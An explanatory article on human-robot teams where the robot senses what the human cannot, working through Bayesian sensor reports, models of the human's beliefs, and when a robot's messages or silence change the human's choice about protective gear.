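# When a robot can sense what a human cannot: sharing beliefs, and relying on the robot's reports

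## A robot that scouts and a human who must decide

Information asymmetry means that one partner in a task has relevant information that the other lacks. Between humans and robots, it often arises because the robot carries a sensor for something no person can see or smell, or because it enters a place before its partner does. The human must then decide what to do based on the robot's report. To work together well, the robot needs to work out what its partner already believes and what is worth reporting, and the human needs to judge how much to rely on the report.

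### One building, one sensor

*The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) describes a simulated mission in which a human and a robot search eight buildings in a foreign town. The robot scans each building first, using a camera, a microphone and a detector for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and declares the building safe or unsafe. The human then chooses whether to put on protective gear before going in. The gear takes time to put on and take off, for example 30 seconds each. If the human meets danger without it, the human dies and the team has to search the whole town again.

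Wang and colleagues used the mission to study trust, but the human's decision about whether to wear protective gear is simple enough to work out by hand. In a simplified version, the robot has only its chemical sensor, and the human cannot see the sensor's output. Wearing gear takes one unit of time and protects the human fully. Entering a dangerous building without gear is as bad as losing 20 units.

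| | Chemicals present | No chemicals |
|---|---|---|
| Gear on | 1 | 1 |
| Gear off | 20 | 0 |

If the human thinks the probability of danger is p, going in unprotected has an average loss of 20p, while wearing gear always has a loss of 1. The human should therefore wear gear whenever p is greater than 0.05.

Now suppose that one building in five contains chemicals. This starting probability, 0.2, is the prior. The sensor gives an alarm in 90% of dangerous buildings and, wrongly, in 10% of clean ones. Each output, "alarm" or "clear", is a reading: what the sensor produces before anyone interprets it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the posterior, the probability after the reading:

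P(danger | alarm) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

P(danger | clear) = (0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.02 / 0.74 ≈ 0.027

Out of 100 buildings, 20 contain chemicals. The sensor gives 26 alarms, of which 18 are right, and 74 clear readings, of which 2 are wrong. After an alarm, the probability of chemicals is 18/26, or about 0.69. This is far above the 0.05 threshold, so the human should wear gear. After a clear reading, the probability is 2/74, or about 0.03, so the human should leave the gear off.

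Without the robot, the prior of 0.2 is four times the threshold, so a sensible human wears gear into all hundred buildings, for a total loss of 100. With the robot, the human loses 26 by wearing gear after alarms and 40 by entering the two dangerous buildings the sensor missed, for a total of 66. The robot reduces the loss by about a third, but the human enters two dangerous buildings unprotected. Someone who ignored the robot would be slower but safer. Whether the trade is a good one depends on the loss of 20 assigned to each unprotected entry into a dangerous building. If that loss were greater than 37, even a clear reading would not justify leaving the gear off, and the sensor would be useless for this decision.

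The evidence in a reading is its likelihood, which is how probable the reading is under each possible state of the building. It does not depend on anyone's prior. An alarm has a likelihood of 0.9 if the building is dangerous and 0.1 if it is safe, a ratio of nine to one. The prior odds of danger are 1 to 4. An alarm multiplies them by nine, to 9 to 4, which is again a probability of 0.69. A clear reading divides them by nine, to 1 to 36. A human with a different prior would apply the same ratio but reach a different probability. Someone who started at even odds would put the probability of danger at 0.1 after a clear reading, and should keep the gear on.

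### Beliefs about the world and about the partner

The robot never has direct access to the true state of the building. It has a belief, a probability for each possible state, and it must act on that. Engineers often model such an agent as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The version that Wang and colleagues built has six parts:

- states, such as where the robot and the human are, which buildings hold chemicals or gunmen, the human's health and the time spent so far;
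- actions, such as moving to a waypoint or declaring a building safe;
- transition probabilities, which give the effects of each action (uncertain here, partly because the human may ignore the declaration);
- the possible observations;
- an observation function, which gives the probability of each reading in each state, misses and false alarms included;
- a reward, which rises with buildings explored and with the human's health and falls with time.

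After a reading, the robot updates its belief, for example to a 33% chance that the farm supply store contains toxic chemicals. It then simulates a limited number of steps ahead and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

A robot can do all this without theory of mind, the ability to represent another agent's beliefs as distinct from one's own. PsychSim, the software behind the simulated mission, provides a version of theory of mind through recursive modelling, in which the robot's model of the world contains a model of the human. The robot estimates the human's preferences from the human's decisions. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (Kolb, Garg and colleagues, 2026) gives a household robot two maps, either of which can be wrong for different reasons: one of where the robot thinks objects are, and an estimated human belief, which records where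 the robot thinks the person thinks they are.

Kolb and colleagues tie their maps to situation awareness, a term from the study of pilots and other operators of complex machines. It refers to a person's grasp of what is around them, what it means and what will happen next. The maps cover only level one, which is knowing what is where. They also hold a single position for each object and no probabilities, so "belief" in this work is simpler than in a POMDP. A human in the chemical example could have excellent level-one awareness of a building's rooms and doors and still lack the one fact that matters for the decision.

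### Three gaps between the partners

**Different sensors.** In the running example, the gap is that the robot can sense things the human cannot. *Toward Task-Based Mental Models of Human-Robot Teaming*, by Goodrich and Yi, proposes a robot "wingman" that accompanies a person on a search and can detect signals people cannot, such as radio transmissions or chemical gradients. The model divides the ground into cells, each with a probability of holding something of interest, starting at 0.5. The robot predicts the person's path, works out how much that path will reveal, and plans its own route to remove as much of the remaining uncertainty as it can without straying too far. The model uses the same Bayesian updating as above, but it assumes the team has one shared belief, updated directly by whatever either partner observes. That assumption removes the hard part, which is getting the robot's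 observations into the human's beliefs.

**Different knowledge of how the world works.** Two partners can see the same reading and still disagree. Suppose the human believes the sensor misses three in ten dangerous buildings, but it actually misses one in ten. After a clear reading, the human puts the probability of danger at 0.077 and keeps the gear on, while the robot puts it at 0.027. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly. In POMDP terms, they disagree about the observation function. They could also disagree about the transitions, such as how fast a gas disperses once someone opens a door.

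Disagreements of this kind also affect plans. Pike, an earlier system for human-robot teams, worked only when everyone on the team had common knowledge. *Adaptation and Communication in Human-Robot Teaming to Handle Discrepancies in Agents' Beliefs* (2023) removes this requirement. The robot uses a logic of nested beliefs to represent which plans each teammate thinks will work. When these beliefs differ during the task, it uses search to decide whether to adapt to its partner or say something.

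Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* that humans and robots each reduce raw observations to a representation, a summary of what matters for the task, and that the two representations may not match. They propose measuring the match by finding the linear transformation that brings the robot's representation closest to the human's, summing the squared errors that remain over all situations, and adding a penalty for every extra dimension the robot uses. A low total means that the robot's representation contains what the human cares about and little else. The measure is hard to apply in practice because nobody can observe a human's representation directly.

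*Achieving Common Ground under Asymmetric Agency and Social Sentience in Communication* argues that humans and robots experience reality differently, which Kruijff calls "asymmetric agency". He concludes that a robot should treat a shared statement as a judgement rather than an objective truth, keep the reasoning behind it, and mark which assumptions still need checking. In an invented dialogue, a human tells the robot that there is a rubble pile in front of it, and the robot replies only that it can see "some rubble ahead". The reply is deliberately vague because the robot has detected something it would classify as rubble but cannot be sure that it is the same pile. Kruijff supports his position with argument and field experience, but reports no experiment on it.

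Different gaps need different fixes. If the human lacks the robot's sensors, the robot can send its reading. But the reading won't help a human who misjudges the error rate, or who takes "clear" to mean that the air is safe to breathe when the robot means that one class of chemical is below the limit of detection.

People may also fail to notice that they and the robot have different information. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022) cites field research in which workers often did not know which information only they had and which only the AI model had. In child welfare, for example, the model may draw on large administrative records, while the worker has heard the caller on the phone. A human outside a building who is similarly confused could dismiss the robot's alarm as a guess based on the building's appearance,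 or defer to the robot about something only the human had seen.

### When the human knows more

AI researchers have given much attention to the opposite case, in which the human knows the goal and the robot must infer it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a two-player game. Both players see the state of the world and receive the same reward, but only the human knows the parameter that determines the reward. In one example, the parameter is how much the human prefers paperclips to staples. The robot learns it by watching the human, and the human has a reason to act in ways that teach the robot. In the scouting case, both partners want to get through the building quickly and unharmed, but only the robot has the readings.

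Bayes' rule works in both directions. In *Communicating Robot Conventions through Shared Autonomy*, Jonnavittula and Losey (2022) apply it to a person using a joystick to steer a robot arm towards a notepad or a marker. The robot multiplies its previous belief in "notepad" by the probability that someone who wanted the notepad would push the joystick that way. Only the human knows which object is the target, and only the robot has the convention that links joystick movements to objects.

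The direction does change how hard the problem is to solve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that their game reduces to an ordinary POMDP, because the only private information is the human's goal, which never changes. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) lets the human and the AI assistant each make private observations repeatedly, which makes the game a decentralised POMDP, a class for which general algorithms need doubly exponential time. Keeping a single running estimate of its partner's beliefs is a sensible shortcut that lets a robot avoid this computation.

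The term "information asymmetry" has referred both to robots knowing less than humans and to humans knowing less than robots. *Plan or not* (2014), an early study of remote human-robot teams, used it for a robot with incomplete information about the task. Patel and Chernova (2026) address both cases in *Robots That Take Initiative*. Clarifying questions correct the robot's belief about what the user values, and explanations correct the user's belief about the world or the robot's actions. Both aim to maximize net value for the user. In their example, a user steps out to cross a road without seeing an oncoming car. The robot should not help with the crossing because it has seen the car, even though its estimate of the user's values has not changed.

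### From remote-controlled cameras to robots that choose what to report

The first known use of robots in urban search and rescue followed the attack on the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001. Murphy, whose university team took part, describes the work in *Trial by Fire* (2004). Crews used small robots to look for victims and quicker ways to excavate, inspect the structure and detect hazardous materials. The robots went 5 to 20 metres into the rubble, while a camera on a pole reached about 2 metres. They found remains but no survivors. Human operators steered all the robots, which Murphy attributes to the complexity of the rubble, the limits of the sensors and the reluctance of users. Rescue workers at the time would not consider a machine that searched alone and gave a yes-or-no answer, because their organisations have several people check any finding.

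The robot supplied the images, and the operator had to interpret them. At the World Trade Center, something blocked the robot's camera for an average of 18% of each run. Burke (2004), in *Moonlight in Miami*, studied five operators in a disaster training exercise and found that they struggled to build situation awareness from the robot's view and turned to teammates for help. They spent much of their talk relating the picture on the screen to what the team already knew. The sample was small, but in this exercise access to the robot's raw data did not remove the asymmetry between robot and operator.

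Progress over the next decade was slow. In July 2012, Kruijff's group took robots into an earthquake-damaged church in Mirandola, in northern Italy. The robots did not speak, and people still steered them remotely. Kruijff argued that autonomy would make communication more necessary, because operators who lose track of what a robot is doing stop trusting it and take back the controls. *Human Robot Teaming in Urban Search and Rescue* (2015) still described the rescue robots then in use as "little more than remotely controlled cameras".

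Later systems began to interpret what the robot sensed. In *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (2025), a robot followed a planned route through a mock disaster site with two victims, a radiation source and a zone of laser noise. Each participant worked once with indicators that named what the robot had found and once without them, and could take over the steering at any time.

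In *See Something, Say Something*, Oza, Shah and colleagues (2026) let the robot decide what to report. Their patrol robot passes its camera image through a captioning model and a language model, which assesses how severe and urgent a hazard is and who could deal with it. The resulting risk score, from 0 to 10, determines the wording, the alarm and the recipients. A knife in a kitchen prompts a calm inquiry to people nearby, while the same knife in a corridor sets off an alarm and an urgent message that also goes to remote responders. Over more than 60 runs, the system reached 80% detection accuracy, compared with 70% for a version that gave each object the same rating regardless of location. Oza and colleagues concede that this comparison was easy, and that a simple table of locations and danger levels would have been a harder test of the language model.

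The operator in 2001 had a poor picture but could look at it again. A human who receives the message "urgent: knife in corridor" has only the robot's conclusion and cannot check it unless the robot also sends the image.

### The path of a report

A report is any message about the world from a robot to a human. Oza and colleagues borrow four stages from research on crisis management: detecting a risk, interpreting it, communicating it and mobilising a response. The list is sound but omits what the human believed beforehand and how the human interprets the message. With those added, a report in the chemical example takes seven steps.

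1. The sensor produces a reading, alarm or clear, and is wrong one time in ten.
2. The robot turns the reading into a belief, 0.69 or 0.027. These figures hold only if its prior and its model of the sensor are right.
3. The robot estimates what the human believes. Without other news that is probably still 0.2, though the human may have noticed a smell at the door.
4. The robot decides whether to speak at all.
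5. The robot chooses what to send. It can pass on the reading, a probability or a judgement such as "safe". It can also send a recommendation such as "wear your gear", which tells the human what to do and leaves out the evidence.
6. The human works out what the message means and revises their own belief, perhaps with a different idea of how often the sensor fails.
7. The human weighs the result against the threshold of 0.05, usually by feel, and goes in with or without the gear.

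## How the robot estimates what the human believes

After a clear reading, the robot believes that the building is probably safe, but the human outside still has the prior of 0.2 and so stops to put on the gear. If the robot kept only its own belief, it would expect the human to walk straight in. To predict the human's behavior, the robot needs to estimate the human's belief as well as keep its own, and it needs a way to decide which events should change that estimate.

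Most of the methods below assume that people know whatever they were in a position to see. This assumption is the weakest part of these methods, but it makes the problem manageable because a robot can measure where a person stands and which way they face, not what they think.

### Following a person through a house

Kolb and colleagues give their household robot two maps, which start out identical. The robot needs this map in advance, perhaps from a scan made while everyone is asleep, and someone must tell it whenever an object enters or leaves the house. It then updates the maps as follows.

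1. The robot detects objects in its camera image and uses a depth sensor to place each one on its map of the house.
2. It matches what it sees to what it remembers. Within each class of object, such as cups, it pairs the cups in view with remembered cups so that the total distance between them is as small as possible. It then moves the remembered cups to their new positions.
3. It locates the person and estimates which way they are facing from their hips and shoulders, because head direction is hard to read from across a room.
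4. It works out what the person could have seen. It takes the objects on its own map that fall within the person's field of view and draws a straight line from the person to each one, a technique known as ray casting. If a wall blocks the line, the object does not count as seen. Furniture does not block the line.
5. If the person was out of sight for a while, the robot computes a plausible route between the two sightings and checks the lines of sight at every point along it.
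6. It updates the person's map with the objects that passed the check, using the same matching procedure as for its own map.

The objects in the fourth step come from the robot's own map, so the robot can never credit the person with knowledge the robot lacks. If the person puts a plate down where the robot can't see it, the robot's own map and its map of the person's beliefs will both be wrong about the plate, even though the person knows where it is.

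To measure how good the estimate is, Kolb and colleagues compare the robot's version of the person's map with the person's actual map. Within each class c, they pair the objects on map A with those on map B in the way that gives the smallest total distance. They add up these distances and divide by the number of objects, N:

error = (1/N) × Σ minCost(A_c, B_c)

For example, suppose the person believes there are cups at 0 and 4 metres along a counter, and the robot's estimate puts them at 1 and 4 metres. The best pairing has a total distance of 1 metre, so the error is 0.5 metres per object. Confusing two identical cups does not increase the error.

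In the test, which took place in a household simulator, a person returned home to find most objects in new places and walked through the rooms for about a minute, with the robot following. The robot's estimate was off by an average of 0.356 metres per object. When Kolb and colleagues gave the robot the simulator's true object labels, body poses and routes, the error was 0.360 metres, so better perception would not have helped. Some of the error comes from the simulator, which does not give exact camera positions. Even in a house where nothing had moved, the maps were off by up to 0.25 metres. Filling in the person's route made no difference either, probably because the robot was close behind and rarely lost sight of the person. Without this step, the error was 0.345 metres.

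An average error of 0.36 metres can include large mistakes. A robot that is exactly right about nine objects and wrong about a tenth by 3.6 metres has the same average error, and the tenth may be the object that matters.

A more basic limit is that the simulated person had perfect perception and updated their map by the same procedure as the robot. The experiment therefore shows that a robot can reconstruct the beliefs of someone who perceives and remembers as it does, but not how well the method works on real people. The main results also come from a single episode, although Kolb and colleagues say that other random starting arrangements gave consistent findings about perception. They also ran the system on a real robot but report no error figures for it.

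In a demonstration, the robot used the two maps to choose what to tell the person. It listed the objects whose positions on its own map were far from any object of the same class on the person's map. A language model then judged which of them were relevant to an activity such as cooking or doing laundry. Over 207 queries, the result depended heavily on whether the model judged the objects one at a time or as a list. Precision is the share of mentioned objects that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant objects that the robot mentions. The last two columns restate these figures for every 100 relevant objects.

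| How the model judged objects | Precision | Recall | Relevant objects mentioned | Irrelevant objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 0.77 | 0.41 | 41 | 12 |
| As a list | 0.56 | 0.86 | 86 | 68 |

Kolb and colleagues prefer judging objects one at a time, because they expect people would rather get fewer recommendations than wrong ones. That is reasonable for spoons but a poor choice for hazards, since the running example gives a missed hazard a penalty of 20 and a needless precaution a penalty of 1. The figures also measure only the choice of relevant objects, which the researchers checked against a list they had written by hand, and not whether a real person would have been unaware of those objects.

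### Asking people what they know

In an earlier experiment, Kolb and Feigh did ask real people what they believed (*Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams*, 2024). They recruited 42 participants online to cook soup with a robot in a simple video game, and kept the data from the 30 who had taken the task seriously. Each player could see only a half-circle in front of their character. Every 30 seconds the game paused and the player answered two multiple-choice questions, such as where the closest tomato was or how many more soups the team could make.

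Kolb and Feigh later replayed the recordings and estimated each player's beliefs from what had been in view. They tried to predict the players' answers with handwritten rules and with the language model GPT-4. Both methods predicted between 50% and 75% of the answers. Restricting the robot's own view made no significant difference across 14 settings. The players were right about the state of the kitchen roughly 60% to 80% of the time, according to Kolb and Feigh's poster on the study.

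Kolb and Feigh's most informative result, which they mention only briefly, is that the players' answers agreed with the robot's estimate of their beliefs almost exactly as often as with the truth. In this game, a robot that assumed the player knew everything would have predicted the answers about as well as one that tracked what the player had seen. Players quickly saw nearly every change that mattered to the questions. They got answers wrong because they misperceived, misunderstood or forgot what was in front of them, which a line-of-sight check cannot detect.

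Checking the human's line of sight should matter more when people are often out of the room, as in the house with the rearranged objects, and most when the robot scouts a building the human has never entered. Even then, the check can only rule out knowledge. The robot can tell that the human has not seen the back room, but not whether they have noticed what is in the front room.

### The stove and the salt

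Some facts are not visible even to a person standing nearby. In *Anticipating False Beliefs and Planning Pertinent Reactions in Human-Aware Task Planning*, Favier, Shekhar and Alami therefore divide facts into observable ones, which a person can check by looking, and inferable ones, which a person can learn only by watching the action that brings them about or by a special test, such as tasting the water.

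In the main example, a human and a robot are cooking pasta together when the human leaves to fetch the pasta from the next room. The table shows what the robot should expect the human to believe on returning, if the robot has done three things in the meantime.

| Robot's action | Type of fact | Human's belief on returning |
|---|---|---|
| Turns on the stove | Observable | Correct: the stove is on |
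| Salts the water | Inferable | False: there is no salt |
| Cleans the counter | Inferable | False: the counter is still dirty |

The robot makes these predictions by applying two rules in order after every action. First, the human learns all the action's effects if they performed it or were in the same place as the robot just before or just after it. Second, the human learns the current value of every observable fact in the place where they are. All other beliefs stay the same.

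False beliefs are common, and most are harmless. To find the harmful ones, the planner predicts what the human would do next under the estimated human belief and under the robot's own belief. If the actions differ, or the same action would have different results, the false belief is relevant. For example, a human who thinks the water is unsalted will add salt again, whereas one who knows the truth will pour in the pasta, so the belief about the salt is relevant. A false belief about the counter is not, because cleaning it was never part of the human's task. The planner then searches for the smallest set of facts the human needs to learn to remove the problem. It can have the robot tell the human about the salt, or have the robot wait to add the salt until the human is back to see it.

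Favier and colleagues generated 1,536 problems across three tasks, and in 87.5% of them the human started with at least one false belief. Their previous planner, which assumed that everyone immediately knows the effects of every action, solved only 7.1% of the problems with false beliefs. The new one solved all of them, and 72.6% of its plans included a message to the human. The human was simulated and followed the same two rules that the planner used for its predictions, so the perfect score shows that the planner is consistent with its own assumptions.

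In the scouting example, a chemical in the air is like the salt. A human at the door can see that the door is open, but not what is in the air. A human who watches the robot scan the building learns only that it took a reading, not what the reading was.

The human in this model either knows the truth or is wrong, so the model cannot represent someone who is unsure, such as a person who puts the probability of danger at 0.2. The rules can also miss what a person would learn from an object's absence. If the human wrongly believes that the pasta is in the kitchen and then stands in the kitchen, the rules leave the belief unchanged, because "no pasta here" is not on the list of facts a person can observe. The planner then has to correct the mistake with a message that a real person would probably not need.

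### "I think that you think"

The human also has beliefs about what the robot knows, and these affect how the two work together. *A management of mutual belief for human-robot interaction*, by Clodic, Ransan and colleagues, describes a museum-guide robot called Rackham, whose first turns looked incoherent to visitors because they didn't know it had planned a route. The team solved the problem by displaying the route on a map of the museum, which showed visitors where they were going and that the robot knew the way.

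For two partners to share a belief completely, each must hold it, believe that the other holds it, believe that the other believes this of them, and so on without end. No robot can store an endless list, so Clodic and colleagues stop after four levels. Applied to an alarm in the chemical example, the levels are:

1. The robot believes that the building contains chemicals.
2. The robot believes that the human believes this.
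3. The robot believes that the human believes that the robot believes it.
4. The robot believes that the human believes that the robot believes that the human believes it.

The third level fails if the human smells something at the door and runs to warn a robot that already has the alarm. The fourth fails if the human understands the robot's warning and nods, but thinks the robot missed the nod and stops to confirm again.

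If the robot keeps a single best guess at each level, adding a level means storing only one more guess, but getting evidence for that guess is harder. Clodic and colleagues have the robot collect it through conversation. An acknowledgement shows that the human received the message, and a clear answer shows that the human knows the robot has understood their reply. If the robot sees only what might be a nod, it asks the human to confirm.

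The computation needed grows much faster when the robot has to represent the human's uncertainty. *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (Shekhar, Favier and Alami, 2024) replaces the single estimated belief with a set of possible worlds, each a complete version of events that the human cannot rule out. In the paper's example, the human walks to another table while the robot puts a red cube into one of two opaque boxes. As far as the human knows, the cube could still be on the table, in the robot's hand, in box 1 or in box 2. On returning, the human can see that the cube is not on the table or in the robot's hand, which leaves two worlds. The robot then says that box 2 is empty, which leaves only the world where the cube is in box 1.

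If the robot has m choices at each step and takes up to K steps while the human is away, the number of possible histories grows roughly as m^K. Shekhar and colleagues found that planning with three cubes and transparent boxes took about 10 minutes when the robot could take two unseen steps, and about 2 hours 45 minutes when it could take four. The planner does this work before the task begins, but a delay of nearly three hours is too long for a rescue team.

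Each level of nested belief multiplies the number of possibilities, as does each of the robot's K unseen actions. Suppose the robot considers four versions of what the human might believe. In each of these, the human might consider four versions of what the robot believes, which makes 16 combinations. A third level makes 64. Practical systems therefore either stop after a few levels or keep a single guess at each level.

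### Language models as trackers of belief

Handwritten rules cover only the facts that someone thought to include. A vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text, could in principle do without them. *MindPower* (2025) gives an example of what a robot using such a model should write. David leaves a mug on the kitchen table and goes out, and Mia puts it in the dishwasher. When David comes back and looks around, the robot writes that he thinks the mug is still on the table, that the mug is actually in the dishwasher, and that the robot should correct his belief and hand him the mug. This is the same kind of problem as the salt problem, but the robot solves it in ordinary language, without a list of observable facts.

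*CARD* (Majumdar, Kögel and Bulling, 2026) suggests that models often misjudge what another agent has seen. It tested four small open-weight models on images of a grid world in which two agents operate levers to let a third through a series of gates. The models were asked whether a particular agent had seen a teammate's move. They were right 79% to 100% of the time when the agent had seen it, but only 2% to 31% of the time when the move happened outside the agent's field of view. They mostly answered as though the agent had seen whatever happened, which is the same mistake a robot makes when it keeps only one map for both itself and the human.

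The models' internal activity did contain the missing information. Majumdar and colleagues trained a simple classifier on this activity, and it identified the correct statement about what the agent had seen 78% to 94% of the time. Strengthening this signal changed the models' answers about what the agent saw and knew, but had almost no effect on their answers about what the agent should do next.

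Larger models also have trouble acting on what they know about a partner. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) placed teams of AI agents in simulated homes, gave each agent private information and limited how many messages it could send. The tasks required up to three levels of knowledge, such as one agent knowing that a second knows that a third knows the fridge is open. On the hard tasks, seven models correctly answered an average of 45% of direct questions about their partners' knowledge, but none completed any task in all three attempts. Juneja and colleagues traced 37 of the 40 failures they examined to poor handling of who knew what. In one, an agent opened a fridge as planned but never told the teammates who needed to know.

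The process that produced the hard tasks deliberately built on earlier failures, so low success rates were to be expected. On the standard tasks, the gap between knowing and acting disappears or reverses for some models. Gemini-Pro completed 39% of its attempts but answered only 28% of the questions about its partners correctly, so a model can evidently succeed without being able to report what its partner knows. The partners were also other AI agents, whose beliefs may be easier or harder to track than a person's. Stronger models have appeared since these tests, so the scores are probably out of date.

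A possible remedy is to keep the partner's beliefs in a separate component. *Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) describes an experiment in which one agent knows which of two boxes contains a reward, and its partner must work this out from the agent's movements, gaze, facial expressions and words. Eleven vision-language models, none with more than 14 billion parameters, did not reliably change their behaviour when instructed to consider the partner's beliefs. A reference system with an explicit module for those beliefs succeeded in every condition. Its designers specified the module by hand, so the comparison is uneven, but it favours the kind of design that Kolb and colleagues chose for their household robot, which stores the person's map explicitly and uses the language model only to judge which objects matter.

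### When a person looks but does not notice

A separate map does not help if the rule for updating it is wrong. Suppose the robot reports a clear reading and the human goes in without gear. The human passes a leaking drum in plain view in the hallway but does not notice it because they are watching the stairs. The robot sees the drum and now knows that the building is dangerous.

The line-of-sight method would add the drum to the human's map, because the drum was in front of the human's body and no wall was in the way. The rules for the stove and the salt would give the same result, because the drum is observable and in the same place as the human. Both would be wrong, and the mistake is dangerous because the robot won't mention an object it assumes the human knows about.

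*Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks* (Favier, Shekhar and Alami, 2022), which contains an early version of the observability rules, describes a similar case. A man is not paying attention while a robot puts sugar in his coffee and pushes the cup towards him. When he looks up, he can see that the cup has moved but not that it contains sugar. Yet the paper's formal rules define being present as being in the same place, so under those rules he would count as knowing about the sugar. In 2024, Shekhar and colleagues tightened the definition to require both partners to be at the same table and focusing on it at the same time. This is an improvement, but it requires the robot to detect attention, and a person can look straight at a table without noticing everything on it.

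The closest evidence on how often this happens with real people comes from the cooking game. Players nearly always had the relevant changes in view but still gave many wrong answers. Their answers could not show whether they never noticed a tomato or noticed it and forgot. The difference matters little for the robot, because in both cases it assumes the person knows something they do not.

Kolb and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no "seen" with a degree of confidence, based for example on how long an object was in view and at what angle. Suppose the drum makes danger certain, and the human has a 90% chance of noticing it. If they notice it, they put on the gear and lose 1. If they do not, they carry on unprotected and lose 20. The average loss is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9, but a robot that treats "in view" as "known" would predict a loss of only 1.

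The robot could also learn from what the human does next. Suppose someone who notices the drum stops to put on gear 95% of the time, and someone who does not notice it never stops. If the human walks on, the probability that they noticed falls from 0.9 to

(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.31

A single observation of the human's behaviour has overturned a confident estimate based on line of sight. Neither the household robot nor the pasta planner uses behaviour as evidence. The conversational method of Clodic and colleagues comes closest, because the robot waits for a response before concluding that the human has understood.

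The figures of 90% and 95% are invented. A designer would currently have to invent them too, because, as Kolb and colleagues point out, nobody has yet collected a dataset of what people know about their surroundings as they move through a realistic home or workplace.

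## When the robot should speak and what silence means

The robot estimates the human's belief mainly to predict what the human will do if the robot says nothing. It usually has no reason to send a message that would not change the human's action. When a message would change the action, the robot has to weigh the improvement against the time and attention the message takes. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) traces this trade-off to Horvitz's 1999 work on mixed-initiative systems, in which either the person or the machine can start an exchange.

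### What a message is worth

The value of a message is the loss the robot expects if it stays silent, minus the loss it expects if it speaks, minus a penalty for interrupting. The robot uses its estimate of the human's belief to predict what the human will do with and without the message, and its own belief to predict how those actions will turn out.

In the running example, the human wears gear by default, at a loss of 1, so an alarm doesn't change the decision. After a clear reading, going in without gear has an expected loss of only 20 × 0.027 = 0.54, so the human leaves the gear off and the message saves 1 − 0.54 = 0.46. If one unit of loss is the minute it takes to put the gear on and take it off, the robot should send the message as long as it takes up less than about 28 seconds of the human's time.

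The robot's whole benefit, the fall in average loss from 1 to 0.66 per building, therefore comes from good news.

This may seem odd for a scout, whose job is usually to warn people. It happens because the human is already cautious and is deciding only whether to wear gear. Suppose instead that the human wrongly puts the probability of danger at 0.02, perhaps after a run of clean buildings, and plans to go in unprotected. If the robot reports an alarm, the human's probability rises to 0.16, which is enough to make them wear gear. The robot, which puts the probability of danger at 0.69 after an alarm, expects a loss of 13.8 if it says nothing and 1 if it speaks. Reporting an alarm is now worth 12.8, and reporting a clear reading is worth nothing.

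The planner from the pasta example checks only whether a false belief would affect the human's next action. Favier and colleagues call this test myopic because it leaves out how much harm the false belief would do. A robot using it would interrupt the human to prevent a trivial mistake.

### Silence and safe defaults

If the human knows which readings the robot reports, they can also learn from its silence. Suppose every message arrives. If the robot reports only clear readings, a human who hears nothing after the scan can infer that there was an alarm, and should raise the probability of danger from 0.2 to 0.69. If the robot reports only alarms, the human can infer a clear reading from silence and should lower the probability from 0.2 to 0.027. Both rules lead to the same decisions and the same expected loss of 0.66. On a perfect link, reporting only alarms is better because it takes 26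 messages per 100 buildings instead of 74.

Now suppose the link loses 10% of messages, and the human cannot tell a lost message from a deliberate silence. If the robot speaks only when the reading is clear, and silence means "wear gear", a lost message leads to gear the human did not need:

0.26 × 1 + 0.74 × (0.9 × 0.54 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.69

If the robot speaks only on danger, and silence means "safe", a lost message sends the human unprotected into a building where the chance of chemicals is 0.69:

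0.74 × 0.54 + 0.26 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 13.8) ≈ 0.99

| Rule | Loss, perfect link | Loss, 10% of messages lost | Unprotected entries into dangerous buildings, per 100 buildings, 10% lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speak only when clear | 0.66 | 0.69 | 1.8 |
| Speak only on danger | 0.66 | 0.99 | 3.8 |
| No robot, always wear gear | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With the danger-only rule, losing one message in ten removes almost all of the robot's benefit. If the link lost 11% of messages, the probability of danger after a silence would be just over 0.05, and the human should wear gear whether or not the robot had spoken. With the clear-only rule, the expected loss never rises above 1, even if no message arrives.

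Silence should therefore mean that the human takes whichever action would do less harm if it were wrong. This also protects the human when the robot is silent for other reasons, such as a flat battery, an unfinished scan or a mistaken assumption that the human already knows.

The safe default interrupts the human more often than the danger-only rule. If each message that arrives carries a penalty of 0.1, equivalent to about six seconds of the human's time, the danger-only rule is better as long as the link loses fewer than about 1.6% of messages. Few radio links inside a damaged building are likely to be that reliable.

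Another option is to show the human whether the link is working, for example with a light on their radio. Suppose the 10% of messages that get lost are all lost during outages that also turn off the light. The human can wear gear when the light is off and trust the robot's silence when the light is on. The expected loss is 0.9 × 0.66 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.69, the same as for the clear-only rule but with far fewer messages. The light does not help if messages can get lost while it is on.

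### A patrol robot that plans its reports

In *A Unified Decision-Theoretic Model for Information Gathering and Communication Planning*, Renoux, Veiga and colleagues (2020) have the robot account for lost messages when it plans. Their model, the com-POMDP-IR, is a POMDP that also rewards the robot for gathering and sharing information. In their example, a robot patrols a corridor with three positions and earns a reward each time it reaches the end it is heading for. An alarm light in the middle is red or green, and a human operator elsewhere cannot see it. At each step the robot either moves or looks at the light, and it also sends "red", "green" or nothing.

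The robot keeps track of its position, its current goal and the colour of the light. It also keeps a duplicate of the colour, which represents what the operator believes. This is an estimated human belief with one level of nesting, and it has probabilities, which the household robot's maps lack. The designer sets two numbers that determine how the duplicate changes:

- θ1 is the probability that a message gets through, so a 10% loss means θ1 = 0.9.
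- θ2 is the probability that the operator's belief stays the same when the robot sends nothing. It is below 1 if the operator also gets information from elsewhere.

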